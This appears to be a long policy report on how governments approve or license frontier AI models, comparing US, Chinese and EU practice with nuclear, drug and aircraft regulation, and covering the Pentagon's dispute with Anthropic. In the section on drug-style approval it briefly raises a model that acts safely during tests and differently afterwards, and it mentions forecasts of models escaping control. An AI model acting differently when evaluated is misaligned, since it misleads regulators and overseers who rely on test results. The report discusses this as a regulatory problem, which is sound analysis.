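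On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the accord's six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

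The companies agreed to these dates voluntarily. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding but said the meeting added "heft" to it.

The known terms do not give the SI Force power to license, block or fine anyone. Its leaders are powerful mainly because of their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it might argue that a lab did this by publicly promising an audit and never arranging one. Michael's department buys AI and has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company would therefore have reason to take a warning from these officials seriously.

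### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that these events amount to de facto licensing and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It says Trump now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets early access to them and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress.

The White House describes a partnership in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It promises to work "hand-in-hand" with industry, denies being in the business of picking winners and losers, and repeats that the order authorises no compulsory licence.

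Both sides rely on the same few events, and their disagreement is mostly about what would have happened if a company had refused.

| Event | Documented or reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce required a licence for foreign access, and lifted the requirement after Anthropic made security commitments | Commerce wanted to frighten other labs, or to punish Anthropic |
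| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request, and reportedly got clearance for a broad one | OpenAI would have received an order if it had refused |
| Unpublished framework, August | The June order called for a framework, and officials reportedly finished one | Labs must satisfy it before they can release a model |
| SI Force deadlines, December | Six companies agreed to the dates | A company that missed them would suffer for it |

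Commerce's June letter to Anthropic went beyond de facto licensing by imposing a formal licence requirement, whatever a court might decide about its authority to do so. The Center thinks the letter starkly contradicts the order Trump had signed ten days earlier. It does contradict the spirit of the order, but Trump had disclaimed only a licensing power based on section 3, and Commerce relied on a different law.

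GPT-5.6 is the better example of de facto licensing. OpenAI delayed the model's broad launch because officials asked it to, though no public order required this, and went ahead only after they had reportedly agreed. The Center is sure that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, when it lost its best product overnight. That is very likely, but OpenAI gave a different reason. It described the limited preview as a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

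A repeatable process would turn one episode into a system. Like the Center, the December article in Transformer on the current bills treats approval before release as the administration's existing practice. But the strongest public evidence concerns a single model that OpenAI held back for 12 days. The Center is right about the whole system if the framework sets a standard and companies wait until officials find that they have met it, but right only about the summer of 2026 if companies can launch when they like after showing their models to the government.

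In all these cases, officials controlled the release of a finished model or access to it. None of them is known to have asked a company to delay a training run. The June letter came closest to affecting development, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models until the exemption for Mythos 5 two weeks later. An order like that could slow research at a lab with many foreign researchers. The framework also lets companies consult the NSA about models still under development, so officials may hear about some models early. Neither the letter nor the framework lets the government refuse a training run.

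### The risk of punishment and favouritism

An official with an unwritten power to hold back a model can use that power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress gives several examples. Officials could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. They could delay one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president or his family had invested. Or they could privately demand changes to a model's output about politics before allowing its release.

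These examples are hypothetical, but the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute before the export controls. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, four months earlier. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this had led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, and if other companies' models had the same flaws, as Anthropic maintained, the choice is hard to justify on security grounds.

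Other facts make retaliation seem less likely. Officials also held back OpenAI's model, although OpenAI was not in a comparable dispute with them. Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, but Fable 5 was already in public use with a reported flaw, and OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, which is a short time for a punishment. Even the Center allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The public evidence does not settle the motive, and the secrecy makes it hard for officials to show they acted in good faith, even if they did.

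Most proposed remedies would put the unwritten power in writing. The Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Just Security's lawyers suggest that Commerce publish guidance explaining what the threat is and what a company must do to remove it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Congress could fix that by giving one of those jobs to another agency.

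Several of these safeguards are slow. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a court or Congress could easily take longer to decide. A rule requiring officials to give written reasons within a day or two would have helped Anthropic more than a right to sue. Officials would sometimes have to keep details secret, because publicly describing how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, but they could show the details to a judge in private.

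A private request is harder to control than an order. When officials ask a company to wait and it agrees, a court has no order to review, and the company has little incentive to complain about people whose approval it will need again. Congress could make agencies record every request to delay or limit a model and report it to a committee within a fixed time. The Center makes a similar demand, that restrictions be disclosed whatever authority the government uses, but officials could argue that a request is not a restriction.

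The same risk would be greater under training approval. Delaying a release costs a company some weeks of sales, though it can still use the model for its own research, while refusing a training run can put the company a generation behind its competitors. Officials would also have weaker evidence to go on, which would make it easier to disguise a political refusal as a cautious one.

### China's filing system

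China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launching a public generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. This requirement, which in practice covers nearly any general-purpose chatbot, comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023.

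The company first assesses its own model, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there examine the documents and test the service before passing the application to the national office, which publishes lists of services that have completed the process. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration.

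A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a similar national standard, shows what the assessment involves. The company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tested the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Checkers had to examine at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent of those had to pass.

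The list of risks begins with threats to state power and to "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computers. The assessment therefore gives the state strong control over what chatbots tell the public but much less protection against the dangers that led Washington to act on Mythos.

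Chinese companies wait for a filing number before they launch, as they would for a licence, even though the procedure's name, *bei'an*, means filing or putting on record. Officials can withhold the number until they are satisfied, and a company that launches without completing the procedure risks having its service suspended. OpenAI also waited in June, but a Chinese company can read the rule and much of the test in advance.

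The rule does not cover training. It also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese lab can train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing anything under the rule.

The Chinese state has influence through purchasing and party channels, and it can also buy a small stake that carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Such an instruction can prevent a training run or make it slower and more expensive, although no published rule requires consent to train. It is unknown how often officials use this influence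 to stop particular runs.

In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The state could therefore stop companies from sending the weights of some models abroad. The draft is narrower than Lutnick's letter in one respect, since he treated remote access itself as an export.

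### The EU's early warning

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about their most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or after the company learns that it will, which can be before the model exists.

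Labs usually know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect a company to estimate the total computation before it starts the main pretraining run, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The earlier example's planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is thirty times the threshold, so the two-week notification period would start as soon as the lab had made the plan.

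But the lab does not have to wait until it has notified anyone, let alone until the Commission replies. On the 100,000 chips in that example, it would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and would pass the threshold after

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) ≈ 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days

If the lab finalised its plan on the day it started the run and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run would already be about a seventh complete. The Commission could then ask for documents and prepare its own tests, but it has no power under the Act to refuse the run.

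The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter category, and the company must test and red-team it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in this category if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. This partly solves the problem of efficient models that need less computation, but the Commission first has to find out about them.

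These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model through its programming interface or source code, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, roughly the cost of a frontier training run.

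Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can block a model from the European market, but the company can put the model on sale first, and the Commission needs a reason to act. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which arguably leaves a lab's internal use outside the Commission's authority. A lab that never offers its model in the EU does not have to notify anyone there.

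President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Where each system acts

| Stage | United States (federal) | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | No general duty to report or ask | No published duty to ask | Notification for models above 10²⁵ FLOP; the company may proceed |
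| Internal use | No general rule | Outside the filing system | Largely exempt until the model goes on the market |
| Before public release | Voluntary access for the government; OpenAI waited for clearance in 2026 | Security assessment and filing; companies wait | Safety duties, but no approval |
| After release | Export controls, on disputed authority | Officials can suspend the service | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
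| Is there a veto in law? | No general one; Commerce asserted one over foreign access | Yes in effect, over services for the public | Yes, over sale in the EU, but not over training |

A lab planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could start it under any of these systems. It would have to notify the Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe, and file before launching a chatbot in China. In the United States, it might show the trained model to the government and wait for a reply, as OpenAI did. By then it could have been using the model for months to develop the next one.

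## What do nuclear power, medicines and aircraft show about licensing?

In the United States, a company already needs government permission to build a nuclear reactor, test a new medicine on people or sell a new type of airliner. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it started as a state monopoly and Congress later let private firms build and run reactors under licence.

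### From state monopoly to licensed firms

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Owners lost their title and received compensation. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough of the material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though smaller research facilities could stay private. Companies could run the AEC's plants as contractors, but they had to accept frequent inspections and follow its safety and security rules. The president decided at least once a year how much fissionable material to produce.

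Congress gave up this monopoly eight years later. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. The United States did not urgently need the electricity. Rivalry with other states led the government to let private companies in, although such rivalry can also look like a reason for tighter state control.

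The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* required a licence for each reactor, its fuel and everyone who operated its controls. A commercial licence could last up to 40 years, and no foreign-controlled firm could hold one. Before the Atomic Energy Commission granted a commercial licence, the Attorney General had up to 90 days to advise whether doing so would harm competition.

The state still owned the fuel, and private firms could not own it until Congress changed the law in 1964. Utilities paid to use it on terms meant to ensure that no user could build a weapon. Licensees also could not give an employee access to secret nuclear data until federal investigators had reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back the fuel or order the operation of a reactor, and the owner would get compensation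 for any damage.

A government could copy much of this for AI. It could vet staff, write emergency powers into licences, or even own the model weights while private firms owned the data centres. But nuclear fuel is easier to guard than model weights, because an inspector can discover a theft of fuel by weighing what is left, while copying a model leaves the original in place.

### Permission to build with safety questions still open

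Under the 1954 Act, a utility needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it loaded fuel. To get the permit, it only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, and it did not have to submit final technical data. The AEC therefore had to judge a reactor before it existed, which is the same difficulty an authority faces when it approves training runs.

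In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a type engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to say it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC granted a permit anyway, by three votes to one, because waiting might have delayed an important programme. Its chairman had told Congress before the decision that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The permit required the group to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

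*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the reactor reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped.

The AEC could take this risk because a reactor without fuel is harmless. If the company had failed to answer the safety questions, the AEC could have refused the second licence. The utilities would have lost money, but nobody would have been in danger. A model, however, becomes dangerous while the lab is building it, so approving a training run is more like letting a utility load fuel than letting it build the reactor. For AI, the second decision would have to come partway through the run, as in staged approval.

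Nuclear regulators also had trouble with scale. In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when no one had experience running units larger than about 200 megawatts. The larger cores produced so much heat that a meltdown might break through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971 researchers tested that cooling on a model core nine inches long, when a real one was 144 inches. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core.

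The test rig was too unlike a power reactor to prove that a real cooling system would fail, but its results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to predict such accidents. Forecasts of a large model's abilities from small training runs have the same weakness, and AI labs scale up much faster than reactor builders did. Training GPT-6 Astra took about fifty million times as much computation as training GPT-1, while reactors grew about fivefold.

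### How long reactor licensing took and what it cost

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by about 50 per cent. Walker and Wellock report that the average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Either way, the AEC had far too few qualified reviewers when the applications arrived.

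The Congressional Budget Office found in 1979 that planning, licensing and building a reactor took 10 to 11 years, compared with 6 to 7 years a decade earlier. It estimated that each month of delay in licensing cost $8.9 million, roughly $40 million in today's money. A month's delay could cost an AI lab more. The earlier example's 100-day run would cost $360 million to $1.7 billion, so leaving its chips idle for a month would waste about $110 million to $510 million. A lab would normally use the chips for something else while it waited, so these figures are upper limits.

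Licensing explains only part of the nuclear industry's slowdown. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987. New safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed to such delays. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly, labour costs rose and utilities struggled to raise money. The journal article *Nuclear regulation* blames the utilities themselves for the delays after 1974.

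Reviews are now faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, approved construction of the first American small modular reactor after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). In November it granted a construction permit on an 18-month schedule for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, which still need a separate operating licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). Reviews of this length suit a plant that may run for decades, but they would be useless for AI, where Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls about thirtyfold in 18 months.

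Nuclear power has an excellent safety record. Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, and that coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. Strict licensing is probably part of the reason nuclear power is so safe. But if it also kept utilities burning coal instead of building reactors, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. People blame a licensing authority for accidents, but almost never for the deaths that a plant it delayed would have prevented.

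### Medicines

A drug company can make a new molecule in its laboratory and test it on animals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before it gives the drug to people, it must file an application describing the molecule, the animal results and the planned trial. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may begin. One review of applications from 2013 found that the agency put about 9 per cent on hold.

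Drug trials usually go through three phases. The first phase mainly tests safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers, and the later phases test safety and effectiveness in growing numbers of patients. The company then applies to sell the drug. After a 60-day check that the application is complete, the FDA aims to decide within 10 months for an ordinary new drug, or 6 months for one that would be a major advance.

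A new drug takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and fewer than one in twelve drugs that enter trials reach the market, according to a 2021 study by BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association. Most fail in trials, before the FDA decides whether to approve them. Of 302 new drugs first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually (Sacks et al., JAMA, 2014). Most of the delay therefore comes from the required trials rather than the FDA's review.

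Economists have tried to compare the harm from slow approval with the harm from mistaken approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews got faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that were later withdrawn had cut this by at most 56,000 years. The faster reviews seem to have been worth the risk, though they came from more staff and not from lower standards.

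Deadlines can also make approval less safe. A team led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, rushed reviewers tend to say yes, and any AI law that gives officials a fixed number of days could create the same problem.

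Mistakes can also take years to find. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not see the drug's effect until researchers compared large groups of patients.

### Does drug approval carry over to AI?

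Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether AI could have a similar system. They define approval regulation as a rule that makes a firm test its product and lets a regulator use the results to decide whether the firm may continue. The veto and the tests strengthen each other. A company that needs approval tests more than it otherwise would, and it behaves well because it will want approval for its next drug too.

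For licensing to work, officials need to know what the product is, who is making it, whether the tests took place and what could go wrong. Drugs largely meet these conditions. A molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and toxicologists know to look for liver damage because they have seen so much of it. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or gives it new tools. Experts also have no list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, comparable to the known side effects of drugs, so they cannot reliably estimate how likely each one is.

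Two differences between drugs and AI models make it particularly hard to apply drug-style approval to AI. First, hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but thieves may want a model that failed a safety test. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs and data centres. Second, a model, unlike a drug, might learn to act safely during tests and behave differently afterwards, so a regulator could be misled even with plenty of test results.

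AI meets some of the conditions better than Carpenter and Ezell feared in their 2024 paper. They regard enforcement and the lack of agreed signs of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles. Enforcement now looks manageable for frontier runs within one country, because officials can find the few frontier labs and most of their chips. Agreeing on signs of catastrophic risk still looks difficult, although tests of hacking ability have become much more convincing than forecasts of whether a model would escape control.

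They do not rule out an FDA for AI, because the FDA took decades to develop. From 1906 the government could only act against drugs already on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required safety review before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof of effectiveness. They suggest that AI regulators could learn in the same way from reporting duties and lighter rules, but acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them.

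Drug companies often promise the FDA further studies as a condition of approval. Of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 five years later. A regulator that lets a training run start in return for promised tests should therefore withhold permission for a later stage until it has the results.

### Aircraft and the manufacturer's own inspectors

An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early in the design of a new type, and the two agree on which safety standards the design has to meet. The maker then builds and tests prototypes, which need special permission to fly. Once the design has met every standard, the FAA issues a type certificate, and the maker can sell aircraft of that type.

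The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this, and about 45 FAA staff supervised them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to lift its nose in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as before and allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

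MCAS became more powerful after officials had formed their view of it. The same could easily happen with an AI model, because a lab might let it use more computation when answering, or connect it to other software, after the evaluators had finished. An approval should therefore specify which changes require a new review. The case is also a reason not to let labs choose or employ their own evaluators without close supervision, as some current American proposals would.

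The conditions that make approval workable vary across the three industries:

| Question | Reactors | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the approved product stay the same? | Mostly; the NRC reviews significant design changes | Yes | Mostly; the FAA must approve design changes | No; labs and users keep changing it |
| Do experts agree on the tests? | Largely now, but not in the 1960s | Yes | Yes | For some abilities, but not for loss of control |
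| Can officials see failures? | Yes, through instruments and resident inspectors | Usually, but some take years to appear | Yes, from flight recorders and incident reports | Some; misuse and internal accidents may stay hidden |
| When does the danger begin? | When the operator loads fuel | When people take the drug | When the aircraft flies | During training |

Of the three industries, only nuclear power requires permission before anyone builds the product. Drug and aircraft regulators step in when the product first puts people at risk. For a model that seems safe enough inside a well-guarded lab, the equivalent moment is internal use or release, so drugs and aircraft are better precedents for approval at those stages than for approval of training. They are precedents for approval of training only if a partly trained model is already dangerous to have.

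### Delay and the figure for aircraft reviews

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro uses aircraft to argue against a check before release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published the article in May 2026, after a White House adviser had compared a possible AI rule to FDA review. Castro thinks the comparison fails because drugs go into people's bodies, while AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing. He also thinks officials would make technical decisions political and foreign developers would carry on regardless.

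He accepts that hacking by advanced models is a real concern but thinks the deeper problem is insecure software, which criminals already exploit without AI. He would give CAISI more money to test models with the companies' cooperation and have the government concentrate on fixing vulnerable systems. These measures are sensible whether or not the government requires licences. They would do little about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because fixing software doesn't protect people from disease.

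His distinction between drugs and software is also weaker than it looks, because the FAA approves flight software. Faults in that software can contribute to fatal crashes, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. The comparison with publishing fits the release of model weights better than it fits an online service that carries out tasks for its users, which does more than publish.

Castro writes that safety reviews for new aircraft take the FAA five to nine years. This matches the FAA's own range for certifying a new type, but it covers nearly the whole development of the aircraft. Boeing applied for its 787 certificate in March 2003, first flew the aircraft in December 2009 and got the certificate in August 2011. The process took more than eight years, but only 20 months of that came after the first flight. The 777 got its certificate about 10 months after its first flight. Boeing spent much of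 the time between first flight and certification on flight tests it would have wanted anyway.

A fair comparison with approval before an AI release is therefore 10 to 20 months, not five to nine years. Castro's objection still holds, because even 10 months would be far too slow for labs that are only a few months apart. It applies less to the FDA's rule for human trials, which gives officials 30 days to object. A 30-day limit suits a security inspection better than a forecast about an unbuilt model, since the run would start by default if officials could not decide in time.

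The nuclear and drug cases suggest that a regulator needs enough reviewers before applications arrive. A shorter legal deadline does not make up for having too few. Longstreth and colleagues point out that understaffed agencies tend to get around tight deadlines by delaying the official start of the review period.

A rigid licence can also slow a project after it has started. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to use a single licence for construction and operation, which Congress and the NRC had intended to speed things up. The builders then found they needed 180 small design changes, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process. AI labs also adjust their data and methods during a training run. A licence for a run should let the lab make routine changes without asking, and require review only for changes that affect security or raise the model's expected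 abilities.

### Do licences protect the largest companies?

A licence costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overly broad rules could keep a few powerful companies dominant. Regulated firms also learn how to deal with their regulator. Newcomers have no reputation yet, and Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company with a good one can expect faster approval.

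Whether this would matter for AI depends mostly on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an application costs $10 million in staff time and extra tests. That would add about 1 to 3 per cent to the cost of the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which ControlAI's training licence would begin, costs only $12 million to $56 million, so the same application would add 18 to 83 per cent. A low threshold could therefore protect the leading labs from smaller rivals, while a high one would barely affect competition at the frontier, because the price of chips already keeps nearly everyone out.

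In nuclear power, money at first limited competition more than licensing did. General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the 1960s market by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars doing it. Few competitors could have afforded such losses, regardless of what the Atomic Energy Commission required.

Governments can also lower the barrier. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from fees, but in 2024 Congress told it to charge developers of advanced reactors less. Their hourly rate in 2025 was $148, less than half the usual rate. Newer companies such as TerraPower and X-energy now have projects with construction permits. In medicine, a small firm can discover a drug and let a larger one take it through approval. Similarly, an AI start-up could sell its methods to a large licensed lab, which would keep the start-up in business but leave the lab in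 control.

### When the regulator takes the industry's side

The AEC had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. This conflict affected its decisions on the Detroit reactor and, later, on research. It moved money from safety tests on existing designs to the breeder programme it favoured, and when the emergency cooling test went badly, it tried to keep the results from Congress. Eventually even supporters of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not do both jobs, and Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, as the NRC's own history recounts.

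Separating regulation from promotion helped but did not fully solve the problem. In 1979 a presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude. The NRC then became much stricter, and in a 1994 survey paid for by utilities, 41 per cent of plant employees said the NRC had retaliated against people who refused its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors accused the NRC of tolerating declining safety at some plants. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed its methods. Industry can influence a regulator through Congress as well as by befriending the regulator's officials.

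The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation in 1996, more than twenty years before the 737 MAX crashes. By the time of the crashes, its problem was that Boeing knew far more about the aircraft than it did. AI regulators would start further behind the companies they oversee. Carpenter and Ezell cite government figures showing more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI might get $100 million a year to examine companies that spend billions. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

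An AI licensing authority would therefore need its own engineers and a duty to protect safety, with no competing duty to promote the industry. After the Detroit case, Congress required the AEC to publish its safety advisers' reports and hold public hearings, and it could copy that reform for AI. The AI authority could publish its advisers' conclusions while keeping security details secret, so that outsiders would know when it overruled them, as the AEC did in 1956.

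## What law would let a government stop a training run or take over a lab?

No American statute lets an official stop a private training run because the model might be dangerous, and the president cannot take over a lab by decree. But the government has older powers over exports, foreign property, military supplies, secrets and its own purchases. In 2026 officials used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic.

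| Power | What the government has to have | Could it stop a training run? | Could it take over a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | A company that wants the business | Only if the company accepts such a term | No |
| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to a foreign person | No, but they can keep foreign staff off the work | No |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency of foreign origin, and property with a foreign interest | Perhaps a foreign customer's run | No |
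| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Indirectly, by diverting chips | No |
| Secrecy rules | Information that the law makes secret | No, but they can restrict who works on it | No |
| A new statute | Congress | Yes | Yes, with compensation |

### Contracts, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can ask its suppliers for almost anything, including security standards, tests or early notice of a training run, but a supplier that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract. Anthropic turned down a term in February 2026, and the government did much more than take away a contract.

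American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

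In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

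On 24 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a threat to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

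Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military procurement code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each statute.

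In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The department's whole written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, later a vice chair of the SI Force, who argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, because a deployed model does not change and the department tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that the department could no longer trust the company. Yet Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

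Lin held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to answer beforehand. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Its lawyers had already retreated from the ban by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

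Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer also supported the government in the appeals court. A commander may reasonably want a supplier that will not object, but Lin left the department free to find one. The department's need for dependable software does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

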